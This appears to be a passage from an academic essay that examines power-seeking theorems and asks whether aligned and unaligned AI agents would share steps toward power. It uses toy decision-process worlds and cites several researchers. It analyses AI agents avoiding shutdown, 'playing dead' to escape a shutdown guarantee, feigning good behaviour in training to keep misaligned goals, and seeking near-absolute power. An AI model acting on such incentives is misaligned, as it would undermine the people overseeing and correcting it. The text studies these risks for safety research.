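A road with turn-offs gives a very different result. Suppose the 100 final states lie along the road, starting with shutdown. At each turn-off the robot either leaves the road and stays in that state forever or drives on, and it can't turn back. The first choice is still between shutdown and everything else, and 99% of goals still favour driving on. But now two agents travel together until they reach the nearer of their two favourites, which takes about 33 moves on average. Each turn-off attracts a different 1% of goals, so two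 independent agents both get past the first ten with probability 0.81, very close to the 0.8 that the general formula guarantees.

The overlap is longer still if the gate and the tree are separated by a corridor where the robot has only one way to go for m moves. Any two agents that both go through the gate then share those m moves. Turner's argument about avoiding the same outcome repeatedly gives the same result if the robot can also shut down at any point in the corridor. Maya and Jonas's year in the warehouse was like this corridor, because no one else would hire them.

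| What lies beyond the first choice | Goals that favour going on | Average number of shared moves | Chance of the same final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall with 99 doors | 99% | about 1 | 1% |
| Tree with 128 rooms | 99% | about 2 | under 1% |
| Road with turn-offs | 99% | about 33 | 1% |
| Corridor of 50 moves, then the tree | 99% | about 51 | under 1% |

The majority of goals favouring the first step is nearly the same in all four worlds, so it cannot determine how long two agents stay together. That depends on how many moves the layout puts before the point where the agents' favourites lie in different directions. Anyone who claims that an aligned and an unaligned AI will share a long accumulation path has to argue that their world resembles the road or the corridor, and a theorem that 99% of goals favour the first step is no evidence that it does.

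A modeller who describes one room as a million slightly different rooms can turn a branch that few goals favoured into one that nearly all goals favour. Turner's *MDPs are not subjective* discusses the objection that the result therefore depends on the modeller's choice of layout. Turner used to accept this objection, but now thinks that the agent's implementation and the dynamics of its task determine the model. Splitting the room changes nothing if the agent's goals can't distinguish between the new rooms, because rooms that always carry the same reward count as one draw. The figures above assume that every final state has its own reward, which is a strong assumption about any real agent.

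### Measuring the overlap

So far "overlap" has meant the number of actions two agents both take before their paths first differ. This is easy to count, but it depends on the order of the actions. Suppose two agents each visit a bank and a mine before going to the same factory, but one starts with the bank and the other starts with the mine. Their overlap is zero, although they do nearly the same things.

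The distance between their visit distributions handles this case better. If agents A and B spend discounted time f_A and f_B in each state, let

distance = (1 − γ)/2 × Σ |f_A(state) − f_B(state)|,

where the sum runs over all states. Since the total discounted time is always 1/(1 − γ), the distance is 0 if the agents divide their time identically and 1 if they have no state in common. For the agents that visit the bank and the mine in opposite orders, it is γ(1 − γ)², or about 0.0001 when γ = 0.99.

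In the world with the hall, two agents that choose different doors spend the first two moments together, at the gate and in the hall, and then stay apart. The distance between their paths is γ², which is 0.81 for γ = 0.9 and 0.98 for γ = 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the agents become more patient. If a corridor of 50 moves is added before the agents part, the distance becomes γ to the power 52. For γ = 0.9 this is 0.004, so the paths count as nearly identical. For γ = 0.99 it is 0.59, so they count as more different than alike, even though the agents make the same moves in both cases. Agents that care about the distant future are the ones that matter for long-run influence, and for them even a long shared beginning can be a small part of the whole.

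Neither measure captures whether the differences matter to the agents. To measure that, we can calculate how much value one agent would lose, by its own standard, if it followed the other's path instead of its own best one. This depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order, so suppose each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The highest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), which gives the 1/2 and 2/3 in Turner and colleagues' POWER calculations. An agent that chooses freely among the 100 final states gets an average of 100/101 per step, or about 0.99. If it follows the other agent to that agent's favourite final state, it averages 0.5, because that state is random with respect to its own goal. Being shut down at the gate would also give it 0.5 on average. If the two have exactly opposite goals, following the other agent gives it only about 0.01.

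Where the agent stops following makes a great difference. If it only follows the other through the gate and then picks its own door, it has 99 final states to choose from and gets 0.99 on average, a loss of about 0.0001. The tree with 128 rooms has several points at which it could stop:

| Forks at which the agent follows the other | Rooms still within reach | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
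| 0 | 128 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 64 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.50 |

Half of all pairs would choose different branches at the first fork, so counting shared steps makes these agents look very different. But an agent that followed the other's choices at the first three forks would lose only about a twentieth of its reward. Most of the loss comes at the last few forks, when few rooms are left. In all of these worlds, an agent in the wrong room can't trade what it has there for something it prefers, as it might with convertible resources.

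The loss also depends on how choosy the agent is. Tarsney distinguishes an agent that is "easy to please", which finds most outcomes nearly as good as the best, from one that is "hard to please", which finds most of them nearly worthless. An easy-to-please agent could follow almost anyone through the hall and lose very little. If a hard-to-please agent values a single room at 1 and everything else at 0, following a random agent gives it 0.01 on average instead of 1. Both would almost always go through the gate, so that first step wouldn't show how much either would lose by following another agent further.

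## Does a result about most goals apply to one particular agent?

The probabilities above treat each agent's goal as a random draw, and the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that real agents' goals are much like that. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he mainly argues against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but some of his objections also matter for the more modest question of which steps two agents would share.

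Thorstad first objects that Bostrom conflates two claims, that power would help with a wide range of goals and that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. This objection has less force against the theorems than against Bostrom, because a reward function can include an agent's scruples by giving a low reward to states in which it has robbed a bank. Thorstad's objections to counting goals are more serious.

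### An agent that prefers shutdown

Thorstad imagines an agent in Turner and colleagues' eight-state world. It values shutdown at 3, each left-hand room at 2, each right-hand room at 1, and the start and the two lobbies at 0. This agent shuts itself down, since 3 per step forever is better than 2. If shutdown swaps values with a room on either side, the agent goes to that side instead.

These eight values have 1,680 different arrangements, which make up the orbit of the agent's reward function. For an agent with unlimited patience:

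- 1,210 arrangements favour avoiding shutdown
- 321 favour shutdown
- 149 are ties.

The majority is nearly four to one, slightly above the three to one that Turner and Tadepalli guarantee for this world. Thorstad's agent is one of the 321. It maximises its own values, not permutations of them, so the other 1,359 arrangements don't affect what it does.

Turner and colleagues write that their results apply to individual reward functions as well as to distributions over them. This means only that the majority described by the theorem exists in the orbit of any single reward function, including that of Thorstad's agent. His agent is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, but the theorem also gives no reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown once its values are known.

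The count could still be useful to someone who doesn't know the agent's values. In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad distinguishes an internal and an external reading of "most". The internal reading is a claim about how a given agent will behave. But an agent that is unsure of its rewards has already taken that uncertainty into account, so the permutations give it no further reason to do anything. The external reading is that the agent's designers or environment could easily have been different, and that the agent would then have learned something like one of the permuted goals. Thorstad thinks this reading needs a separate argument, because the theorems contain no model of learning or training.

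### How easily could the goal have been different?

Suppose Thorstad can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. A man with these values swapped would think robbing her is mildly good and helping her is terrible. Thorstad denies that he could easily have been that man, even with different parents and a different upbringing.

He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. The four values can be arranged in 24 ways, and a crime gets the highest value in 18 of them. With 99 possible crimes, a crime would come out highest in 99% of arrangements. Yet the longer list of crimes hardly puts the old lady in more danger from Thorstad. He says the same about an AI that could either disempower humanity or shut down. If it has even a moderate capacity for moral learning, and reasonable training data, having more ways to do harm shouldn't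 make it much more likely to choose one.

The comparison assumes that training shapes an AI's values about as reliably as growing up shaped Thorstad's. Many people worried about misalignment deny this. Thorstad offers some evidence from an exchange with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. He told it to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is better evidence that the model understood the moral point than that it would act on it. Thorstad also treats understanding and motivation as separate questions in the 2024 version.

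The disagreement is partly about how much weight each possible goal should get. Turner and colleagues write that "in the absence of prior information" we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power when their theorems' conditions hold. They concede that designers' efforts supply such information, although it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

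The measure can easily reverse the result. Suppose training is *w* times as likely to produce any given goal that favours shutdown as any given goal that doesn't. Leaving ties aside, the chance of getting an agent that shuts down is:

| *w* | Eight-state world | Gate and hall with 99 doors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 1% |
| 10 | 73% | 9% |
| 100 | 96% | 50% |

If *w* stays fixed, adding doors eventually makes shutdown unlikely, however large *w* is. At *w* = 100 and a million doors, the chance of shutdown falls to about 0.01%. If training works like this, the theorems give a strong reason to worry about richer environments. But training might settle whether the agent is willing to harm people before it settles the method. In that case the number of methods makes no difference, just as the number of crimes made no difference to the old lady. The theorems don't show which of these accounts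 of training is closer to the truth.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) make a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk. They argue that the question is whether power is useful for the goals future systems will actually have, which may not be typical of goals in general. They say that anyone who thinks those goals will be essentially arbitrary should give clearer reasons. They give the same advice to some critics, including Gallow, whose negative results also assume randomly sampled desires.

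### Dreamland

Thorstad's other main example changes the world instead of the goals. Designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two dream states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or on the right. Most goals then favour entering Dreamland, at every discount rate, by the same theorem that showed most goals favour going right.

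The same reversal happens in the hall with 99 doors, where a patient agent originally goes through the gate with probability 0.99. If 9,801 dream states replace shutdown, each with its own independent reward, the agent's favourite state is in Dreamland with probability 0.99.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two options, both uncomfortable. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then teaching agents about Dreamland would be an easy fix for the threat. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but he thinks it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unlikely, namely counting states without considering how agents value them.

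Turner's view that splitting a room changes nothing for agents that can't tell the parts apart is a version of the second answer. It is less damaging than Thorstad suggests, because we can still count goals after deciding which differences they can depend on. Turner and Tadepalli did this when they limited goals in Montezuma's Revenge to four kinds of item, and they still found a majority, though a much smaller one. The first answer also fixes less than it seems to. Dreamland would attract only agents whose goals distinguish between dreams as finely as between real outcomes, and a paperclip agent has no reason to prefer one sheep-counting state to another.

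But if the number of options depends on which differences an agent cares about, an aligned agent and a paperclip agent can have different numbers of options in the same world. If a branch leads to a thousand futures that differ for people but all contain the same number of paperclips, it gives the aligned agent a thousand options and the paperclip agent one.

### Goals that training could produce

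Turner has since criticised the theorems for a different reason. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a post from March 2024, he wrote that the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. Thorstad objects that an agent's goal isn't a random permutation, while Turner objects that the reward function used in training isn't the agent's goal. Both objections leave the mathematics intact but make it important to know what goals training produces.

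Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to build this into the theorems. They assume that training gives the agent some goal, expressed as a reward function, which may differ from the one the designers used. They then count only goals in the training-compatible set. A goal is in this set if the trained agent takes the best action for that goal in every state it visited in training.

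Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the designers reward the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end instead of to the coin.

Suppose the agent reaches a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Krakovna and Kramar assume that it can't get back from there to any state it saw in training. The rewards for the new states then don't affect how it behaved in training, so swapping them keeps the goal in the training-compatible set. The rest of the argument swaps rewards as Turner and Tadepalli do. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward for some other states repeatedly. If a goal favours shutdown, any state that would give the agent more than one discounted visit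 must have a lower reward than shutdown, so swapping the two rewards produces a goal that favours carrying on.

With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals make avoiding shutdown optimal, so 19 states give at least 95%. For example, a room that the agent reaches on its third move and then never leaves is worth γ²/(1 − γ) visits. The room counts towards *n* if γ = 0.9, when it is worth 8.1 visits, but not if γ = 0.5, when it is worth only 0.5.

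Giving the reward for shutdown only once departs from the original model, where an agent in shutdown keeps receiving it forever. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 16.2 to Thorstad's agent in both models, while shutdown is worth 27 if the reward repeats and 2.7 if it doesn't. The agent therefore shuts down in the original model but avoids shutdown when the reward comes only once.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no state has a negative reward, so continuing never makes things worse for the agent. This rules out an agent that sees most of its next options as harmful and would prefer to stop.

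Their result still partly answers Thorstad, because it no longer counts goals that training has already excluded. But it assumes that training gives no information about the new situation, while Thorstad expects what an agent learns in one place to carry over to others. CoinRun supports him to some extent. The agent that ignored the coin had learned to go to the end of the level, which wasn't what its designers wanted, and it kept doing so in unfamiliar levels rather than following arbitrary rewards there.

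Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal from the compatible set uniformly at random, which is one of the assumptions they would like others to relax. More generally, as *The Veto Variable* says, their result "moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility rather than discharging it".

Recent work on learning gives reasons to doubt that an agent's goal is drawn uniformly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) analyses why training can favour simple policies. Its experiment simplified an earlier study of agents that learn the wrong goal. The optimal policy was to seek a piece of cheese, but in one run, stopping training at an intermediate checkpoint would have left an agent that didn't seek it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a preference for simplicity may lead to misaligned behaviour even when the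 training data single out aligned behaviour as the best solution, because human values are complicated and the alternatives may be simpler.

There are also arguments that training favours power-seeking goals in particular. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent with misaligned goals that behaves well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour earns high rewards, which reinforce its misaligned goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy reward reflects a slight confusion between what is valuable in itself and what is only useful. The policy that maximises this proxy stays at the useful state forever instead of moving on to the real goal. Such an agent would accumulate means without spending them because of how it was rewarded, not because most permutations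 of its goal favour doing so.

*Patterning* (2026), by contrast, suggests that if goals such as power-seeking correspond to identifiable structures inside a model, developers could choose training data that make those structures less likely to form. These arguments all concern particular training processes and disagree about the direction of the bias, so none of them provides a measure that could simply replace the uniform one.

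### Small changes to a safe agent's world

Thorstad's external reading depends on which goals are close to the agent's own. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, study the related question of whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one setting will still not resist in a slightly different one. They change the whole MDP, including its rewards, states and transition probabilities, and measure how far the new one is from the old. Two states are close if they have similar rewards and lead, with similar probabilities, to states that are themselves close.

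An MDP is safe in their sense if every policy within ε of optimal reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. Their main theorem shows that if a safe MDP is changed by a small enough amount, every policy within ε/2 of optimal in the changed MDP reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average.

The theorem requires that no other state closely resemble shutdown. Otherwise the agent can "play dead". Gunter and colleagues construct a world in which every action that used to lead to shutdown now leads to an imitation of it, where the agent earns almost nothing and has a tiny chance of escaping at each step. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the agent stays there for 1,000 steps on average and then leaves. The new world can be arbitrarily close to the old one, yet no near-optimal agent in it ever shuts down.

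A second proved result covers agents whose behaviour is fixed in advance, such as a language model. Here the states are the model's internal representations of its input, together with facts about the world that the model can't see, and the actions are the pieces of text it produces. If inputs in use differ only slightly from those in testing, the probability of shutdown can fall only by a limited amount.

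Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees might cover little. The permitted changes may be too small to be useful in practice. An agent that eventually shuts down may first resist or do harm. The result for near-optimal agents also assumes that we know the agent's reward function, so it doesn't help when training has produced an unintended goal.

Even so, a small change to an agent's values is very different from a permutation of them. Thorstad's patient agent values shutdown at 3 and its next-best option at 2. If every value shifts by less than ½, it still shuts down. Every permutation that stops it from choosing shutdown changes at least two of its values by 1 or more. Swapping the values of helping and robbing the old lady changes each of them by 101. An agent can therefore be in a small minority of its orbit and still be quite safe from modest errors in its training. But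 real training errors may not be modest, since the agent in CoinRun learned a different goal altogether.

### The agent that someone selected

These objections are stronger for the aligned agent than for the unaligned one. There is some case for treating the unaligned agent's goal as a draw from a wide set, because nobody intended the agent to have it. The aligned agent has its goal because a selection process worked, and such goals are presumably rare among the permutations of a reward function. Doubt about whether the majority result applies to the aligned agent also weakens the case that both agents would take the same steps toward power.

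Suppose the unaligned agent takes some step with probability 0.99, and the aligned agent takes it with probability *q*. The probability that both take it is then between *q* − 0.01 and *q*, so it depends almost entirely on *q*, which the counts of permutations don't estimate. A stronger theorem that raised 0.99 to 0.9999 would raise the lower bound to *q* − 0.0001 but leave the upper bound at *q*.

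Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) fits this asymmetry because it limits its claim to planning systems that pursue *problematic* objectives. By default, Carlsmith expects their behaviour to show incentives towards power-seeking. He also takes seriously the possibility that training a system not to seek power in unintended ways isn't very hard if people try to, as evolution never did.

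The asymmetry matters most for shutdown, where the theorems give their largest majorities. Many researchers want an aligned agent to be corrigible, meaning it cooperates when its principals correct it or switch it off. Gunter and colleagues say that how to achieve this is still an open problem. If designers succeed, the aligned agent will let its principals shut it down even when nearly every other permutation of its goal would favour resisting.

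But an agent can accept shutdown from its principals and still resist a rival's attempt to destroy it, and a model with a single shutdown state can't represent the difference. Designers might also deliberately select an agent that gathers resources for its principals, in which case *q* could be close to 1 for many steps. The agents would then act alike because the designers chose a goal with that effect, and the evidence for this would come from how they trained the agent.

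The unaligned agent's goal isn't a random draw from all possible goals either if the agent comes out of similar training. Suppose both agents have goals in the same training-compatible set. By Krakovna and Kramar's definition of that set, the two agents behave identically in every training situation, leaving ties aside. In the first new situation, on Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, the unaligned agent would probably avoid shutdown, and the aligned agent might be one of the few that don't.

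## What conditions make two given agents choose alike?

Some acts would appeal to any agent. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. An aligned and an unaligned agent both have a reason to press it, and we can conclude this without counting how many other goals would favour pressing it. Most real options aren't like this, so two given agents will choose alike only if one option is better by both agents' standards or if their goals are alike in the relevant respects.

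### Some goal favours every act

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) considers a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. He represents her desires as a function that assigns a number to each way the world might turn out. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each world is if she performs the act.

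Gallow proves that if two acts differ at all in their expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. If the consequences differ, one act makes some set of worlds more likely than the other does. Suppose act A gives this set a 60% chance and act B gives it 50%. An agent that values each world in the set at 1 and every other world at 0 expects 0.6 from A and 0.5 from B, so it favours A. An agent with the two values swapped expects 0.4 from A and 0.5 from B, so it favours B.

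Gallow can prove more if Sia can care about the act itself. In what he calls a grand-world decision, the description of each outcome includes which act she chose. Every available act is then the single best one for infinitely many desires. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might calculate more digits in the long run if it stopped to turn people's atoms into computers, but it may prefer not to interrupt its calculations. Gallow thinks real decisions are grand-world decisions. He notes that many formal studies of convergence, including the one by Turner and colleagues, assume otherwise.

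Gallow calls these results warm-up exercises because Bostrom's thesis only concerns what agents are likely to do. They matter more for a claim about two given agents. If each act has fixed odds of being chosen, the acts alone can't guarantee that two agents will choose the same one.

### Three biases, but none towards resources

Gallow next asks what Sia would probably do if her desires were drawn at random. He assumes that every world has the same average value across the possible desires, that values above and below this average are equally likely, and that the value of one world gives no information about the value of another. Under these assumptions, if Sia has only two acts to choose from, she is equally likely to prefer either. He finds three biases when she has more acts to choose from or makes several choices in a row.

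Sia favours acts that leave less to chance. If each world's value follows the same normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. An act with four equally likely outcomes therefore has half the spread of an act with a certain outcome. Averaging over many outcomes brings an act's expected utility closer to the mean, so an act with a certain outcome is more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst.

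She also tends to keep her current desires. Suppose she can choose between prizes *a* and *b* if she keeps her desires, but will take *a* if she changes them. Two of the three possible worlds are then ones where she keeps her desires. If the values of the three worlds are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

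For a similar reason, Sia favours options that leave her more choices later. Suppose someone offers her a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. On the first day, she compares that day's prize with the best of the later ones. With ten prizes whose values are drawn in the same way, she waits 90% of the time.

Resource acquisition isn't on this list. Gallow accepts that resources are often worth having, but an agent also has to weigh the drawbacks of getting them. If Sia only wants to bring someone milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery. He also sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance.

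He also doesn't think that a bias towards later choices is a bias towards power, or even towards staying alive. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. This gives her eleven plans, ten of which begin with playing. If she were equally likely to adopt each plan, she would probably play, although an agent that played all ten rounds would survive only 16% of the time.

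Gallow's result about resources depends heavily on the assumption that an agent's values for different worlds are independent. Under that assumption, an agent that loves a world with 1,000 paperclips is no more likely than any other agent to like a world with 999. Real goals usually have more structure. An agent that values every additional paperclip can nearly always use more steel, and so can one that values every additional hospital. This structure can lead both agents to seek steel, but we need to know something about their goals to predict that it will.

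Without such knowledge, agreement is hard to guarantee. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision among *n* acts, Sia chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three acts, each has a probability of at least 25%, so at most half of random agents choose any one act. Two independent agents would both choose the most popular act at most a quarter of the time.

### Power that helps every agent

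Tarsney looks for conditions under which one position is better than another no matter what the agent wants. He compares positions by the lotteries they make available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. An agent selects a lottery by adopting a strategy.

He then distinguishes three degrees of convergence. Suppose a random agent chooses between two positions, one of which offers more of some kind of power. That kind of power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the other, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution of goals that has no bias between outcomes, doesn't rule out any range of goals, and gives probability zero to agents that are indifferent to everything.

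Tarsney tests four ways of saying that position *a* gives more power than position *b*:

| Relation | What it requires | Degree of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | *a* offers every lottery that *b* does, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | *a* extends the set of lotteries in *b* in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion, after swapping some outcomes in *b* | Weak |
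| Permuted interiority | interiority, after swapping some outcomes in *b* | Strict |

Suppose an agent in position *b* can't affect anything, and outcomes X, Y and Z each have a chance of 1/3. In position *a*, the agent can choose either the same lottery or one that gives X a chance of 1/2, Y 1/6 and Z 1/3. Position *a* has more power by inclusion, because its options include the only one available in *b*. An agent that prefers X to Y wants to be in *a*, but one that prefers Y to X is indifferent between the positions because it has no use for the extra option.

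Now suppose that position *a* instead lets the agent move up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. This is power by interiority. An agent that values X, Y and Z at 1, ½ and 0 has an expected utility of 0.5 in *b*. In *a*, it can move 0.1 from Z to X, which raises its expected utility to 0.6. An agent with the opposite values moves 0.1 from X to Z and also gets 0.6. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another can gain by moving probability to the one it prefers, so every such agent prefers *a*.

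An aligned and an unaligned agent would therefore both choose the position with more of this kind of power, even if their goals were directly opposed. Tarsney says that money, energy and computing power might provide it if they make an agent more effective at whatever it attempts. Survival typically provides it too, because a dead agent is left with a single lottery, which it could probably have had by staying alive and doing nothing. But he admits that these examples are idealised, and that real options will rarely if ever be related in this way, because most actions close off some possibilities.

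The permuted relations are easier to satisfy, but they don't bind two given agents. They resemble the comparisons by Turner and colleagues, which look for a copy of one set of options inside another. Suppose that position *a* offers every lottery in which X has a chance of at least 1/2. Position *b* offers only one lottery, with an 80% chance of Y and a 10% chance each of X and Z. If X and Y swap places, this lottery falls well inside the set that *a* offers. The best that three simple agents can do is:

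| What the agent wants | In *a* | In *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Only X | 1 | 0.1 |
| Only Y | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Only Z | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Two of the three goals favour *a*, but an agent that wants X and an agent that wants Y choose differently from the start. Permuted inclusion gives even less reason to expect two agents to choose alike, because the extra options in *a* may appeal only to agents that would have chosen *a* anyway.

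Interiority is compatible with Gallow's claim that every act in a grand-world decision is best for some desires, because the two results let an agent care about different things. Tarsney assigns utilities to final outcomes. If outcomes also included how the agent reached them, no outcome available after one act would be available after another, so neither act's set of lotteries could contain the other's. He acknowledges that an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, in which case no kind of power would be absolutely convergent. He suggests that when we know nothing about an agent's values, such an aversion is as likely as an attraction. But designers might give an aligned agent this aversion, and it would then refuse power that an unaligned agent would accept.

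Two agents that would both take extra power if it had no downside can also choose differently when it has one. In the three-outcome example, suppose that an agent trying to reach the better position, *a*, might fail and then be certain to get Z. An agent that values X and Y at 1 and Z at 0 would get about 0.67 in *b* and 0.77 in *a*, so it accepts a risk of failure of up to 13%. An agent that values only X would get 0.33 in *b* and 0.43 in *a*, so it accepts a risk of up to 23%. At a risk of 20%, only the second agent tries to reach *a*.

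### Eliminating an outcome or boosting one

These four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could be convergent in the sense he wants, so the incompleteness isn't just a weakness of his definitions.

His proof uses a choice between two positions, which I'll illustrate with ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate one outcome, and each of the other nine then has a 1/9 chance. In the second, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/4, which leaves each of the others with a 1/12 chance.

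| Agent | If it eliminates an outcome | If it boosts an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome (0) and values the rest at 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Wants one outcome (1) and values the rest at 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The first agent eliminates the outcome it dislikes, because boosting a different outcome would leave the disliked one with a 1/12 chance. The second agent boosts its favourite, because eliminating one of the others would leave its favourite with only a 1/9 chance. Both agents want power over what happens, but they choose different first actions because they want different kinds of power.

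Averaging over many goals doesn't determine which position gives more power, because the result depends on whether most of those goals resemble the first agent's or the second's. Either kind of set can satisfy Tarsney's conditions.

An aligned and an unaligned agent might differ in this way. If the people an aligned agent serves would be content with many futures but want to avoid a few catastrophes, its goal resembles the first agent's. The goal of a paperclip agent that cares about only one kind of future resembles the second agent's. If each had to make the other's choice, the first agent would lose only a twelfth of its expected utility by entering the position where it can boost an outcome, while the second would lose more than half by entering the position where it can eliminate one.

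### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks convergence is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute power, which he defines as the ability to produce any outcome with certainty. For any agent that cares only about outcomes, no position is better. Expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so the ability to produce nearly any outcome with near certainty is nearly as good.

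In the earlier example with ten outcomes, one agent dislikes a single outcome and the other wants a single outcome. If all ten are equally likely without further power, the first agent's position is worth 0.9 to it and the second's is worth 0.1. Each agent can try to gain the power to bring about any outcome it chooses with a 99% chance, with the other 1% divided equally among the rest. Having that power is worth about 0.999 to the first agent and 0.99 to the second. If they lose nothing by trying, both will try to gain it, although their goals are very different.

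If the attempt is risky, the two agents may choose differently. Suppose that failure leads to the outcome the first agent dislikes, and that the second doesn't want it either. The first agent tries only if the chance of failure is below about 10%, because it already expects a good outcome nine times out of ten. The second tries if it is below about 90%. Tarsney makes the same exception more generally, saying that most agents have reason to seek near-absolute power unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to get it.

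He also expects that we can learn relatively little from convergence about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power. In such a world, seeking power is typically risky and may mean giving up attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life.

An aligned and an unaligned agent in the same world might both prefer absolute power to anything else, but they can't both have it if they want different things and won't defer to each other. In that case, one can be sure of getting its way only if the other can't prevent it. Agents who do defer to each other can all have absolute power at once. In one of Tarsney's examples, some friends order a pizza together, and each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza.

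### When two goals have the same best policy

The other thing that can make two agents choose alike is their goals. Researchers who study how machines learn reward functions have worked out exactly when two such functions lead to the same behaviour. They usually write the reward as R(s, a, s′), where *s* is the current state, *a* is the action and *s′* is the next state.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified another harmless change, known as potential-based shaping. Give each state any number Φ, called its potential, and let the new reward be

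R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose that, on the robot's workbench, the generator room has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the paperclip robot gains a bonus of 4.5 when it enters the generator room and loses 5 when it leaves one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 4.5, so the two cancel. Going to the mill is still worth 8.1 and going to the press 4.5. The robot would therefore make exactly the same choices as before, though someone who looked only at the new rewards might conclude that it values generators for their own sake.

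Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change to the reward function can alter the optimal policy unless we know more about the environment. Two agents therefore share their optimal policies in every environment only if they have the same goal, up to scaling and shaping. An aligned and an unaligned agent have conflicting final goals, so they can't meet this condition.

In a single environment, many more pairs of goals have the same optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition. It must be possible to assign each state a value Ψ(s) such that, under the second goal,

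expected [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under the first goal. In other words, every action that is best for the first agent must also be best for the second, and every other action must be worse for both.

Suppose a second robot joins the paperclip robot at the workbench. It also earns 1 per step at the mill, but it earns 0.9 at the furnace and nothing at the press. With γ = 0.9, both robots go through the generator room to the mill, and they satisfy the condition at every state. But if the mill breaks down, the paperclip robot goes to the press and the second robot goes to the furnace. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) warns of the same problem when engineers test a learned goal by watching the agent. If a user ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst and the agent ranks them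 A, C, B, the agent behaves perfectly until A is out of reach, then goes to C, the user's least favourite.

A change in the odds can also make two agents choose differently. Suppose a survey is equally likely to find copper or coal. An agent that values copper at 1 and coal at 0 expects a reward of 0.5 from the survey, and so does an agent with the opposite values. At a new site with a 90% chance of copper, the survey is worth 0.9 to the first agent and 0.1 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for every action whose outcome odds differ between two environments, two goals can agree on the action's expected reward in the first environment and differ by any amount in the second. This result depends on letting rewards vary with the action's outcome.

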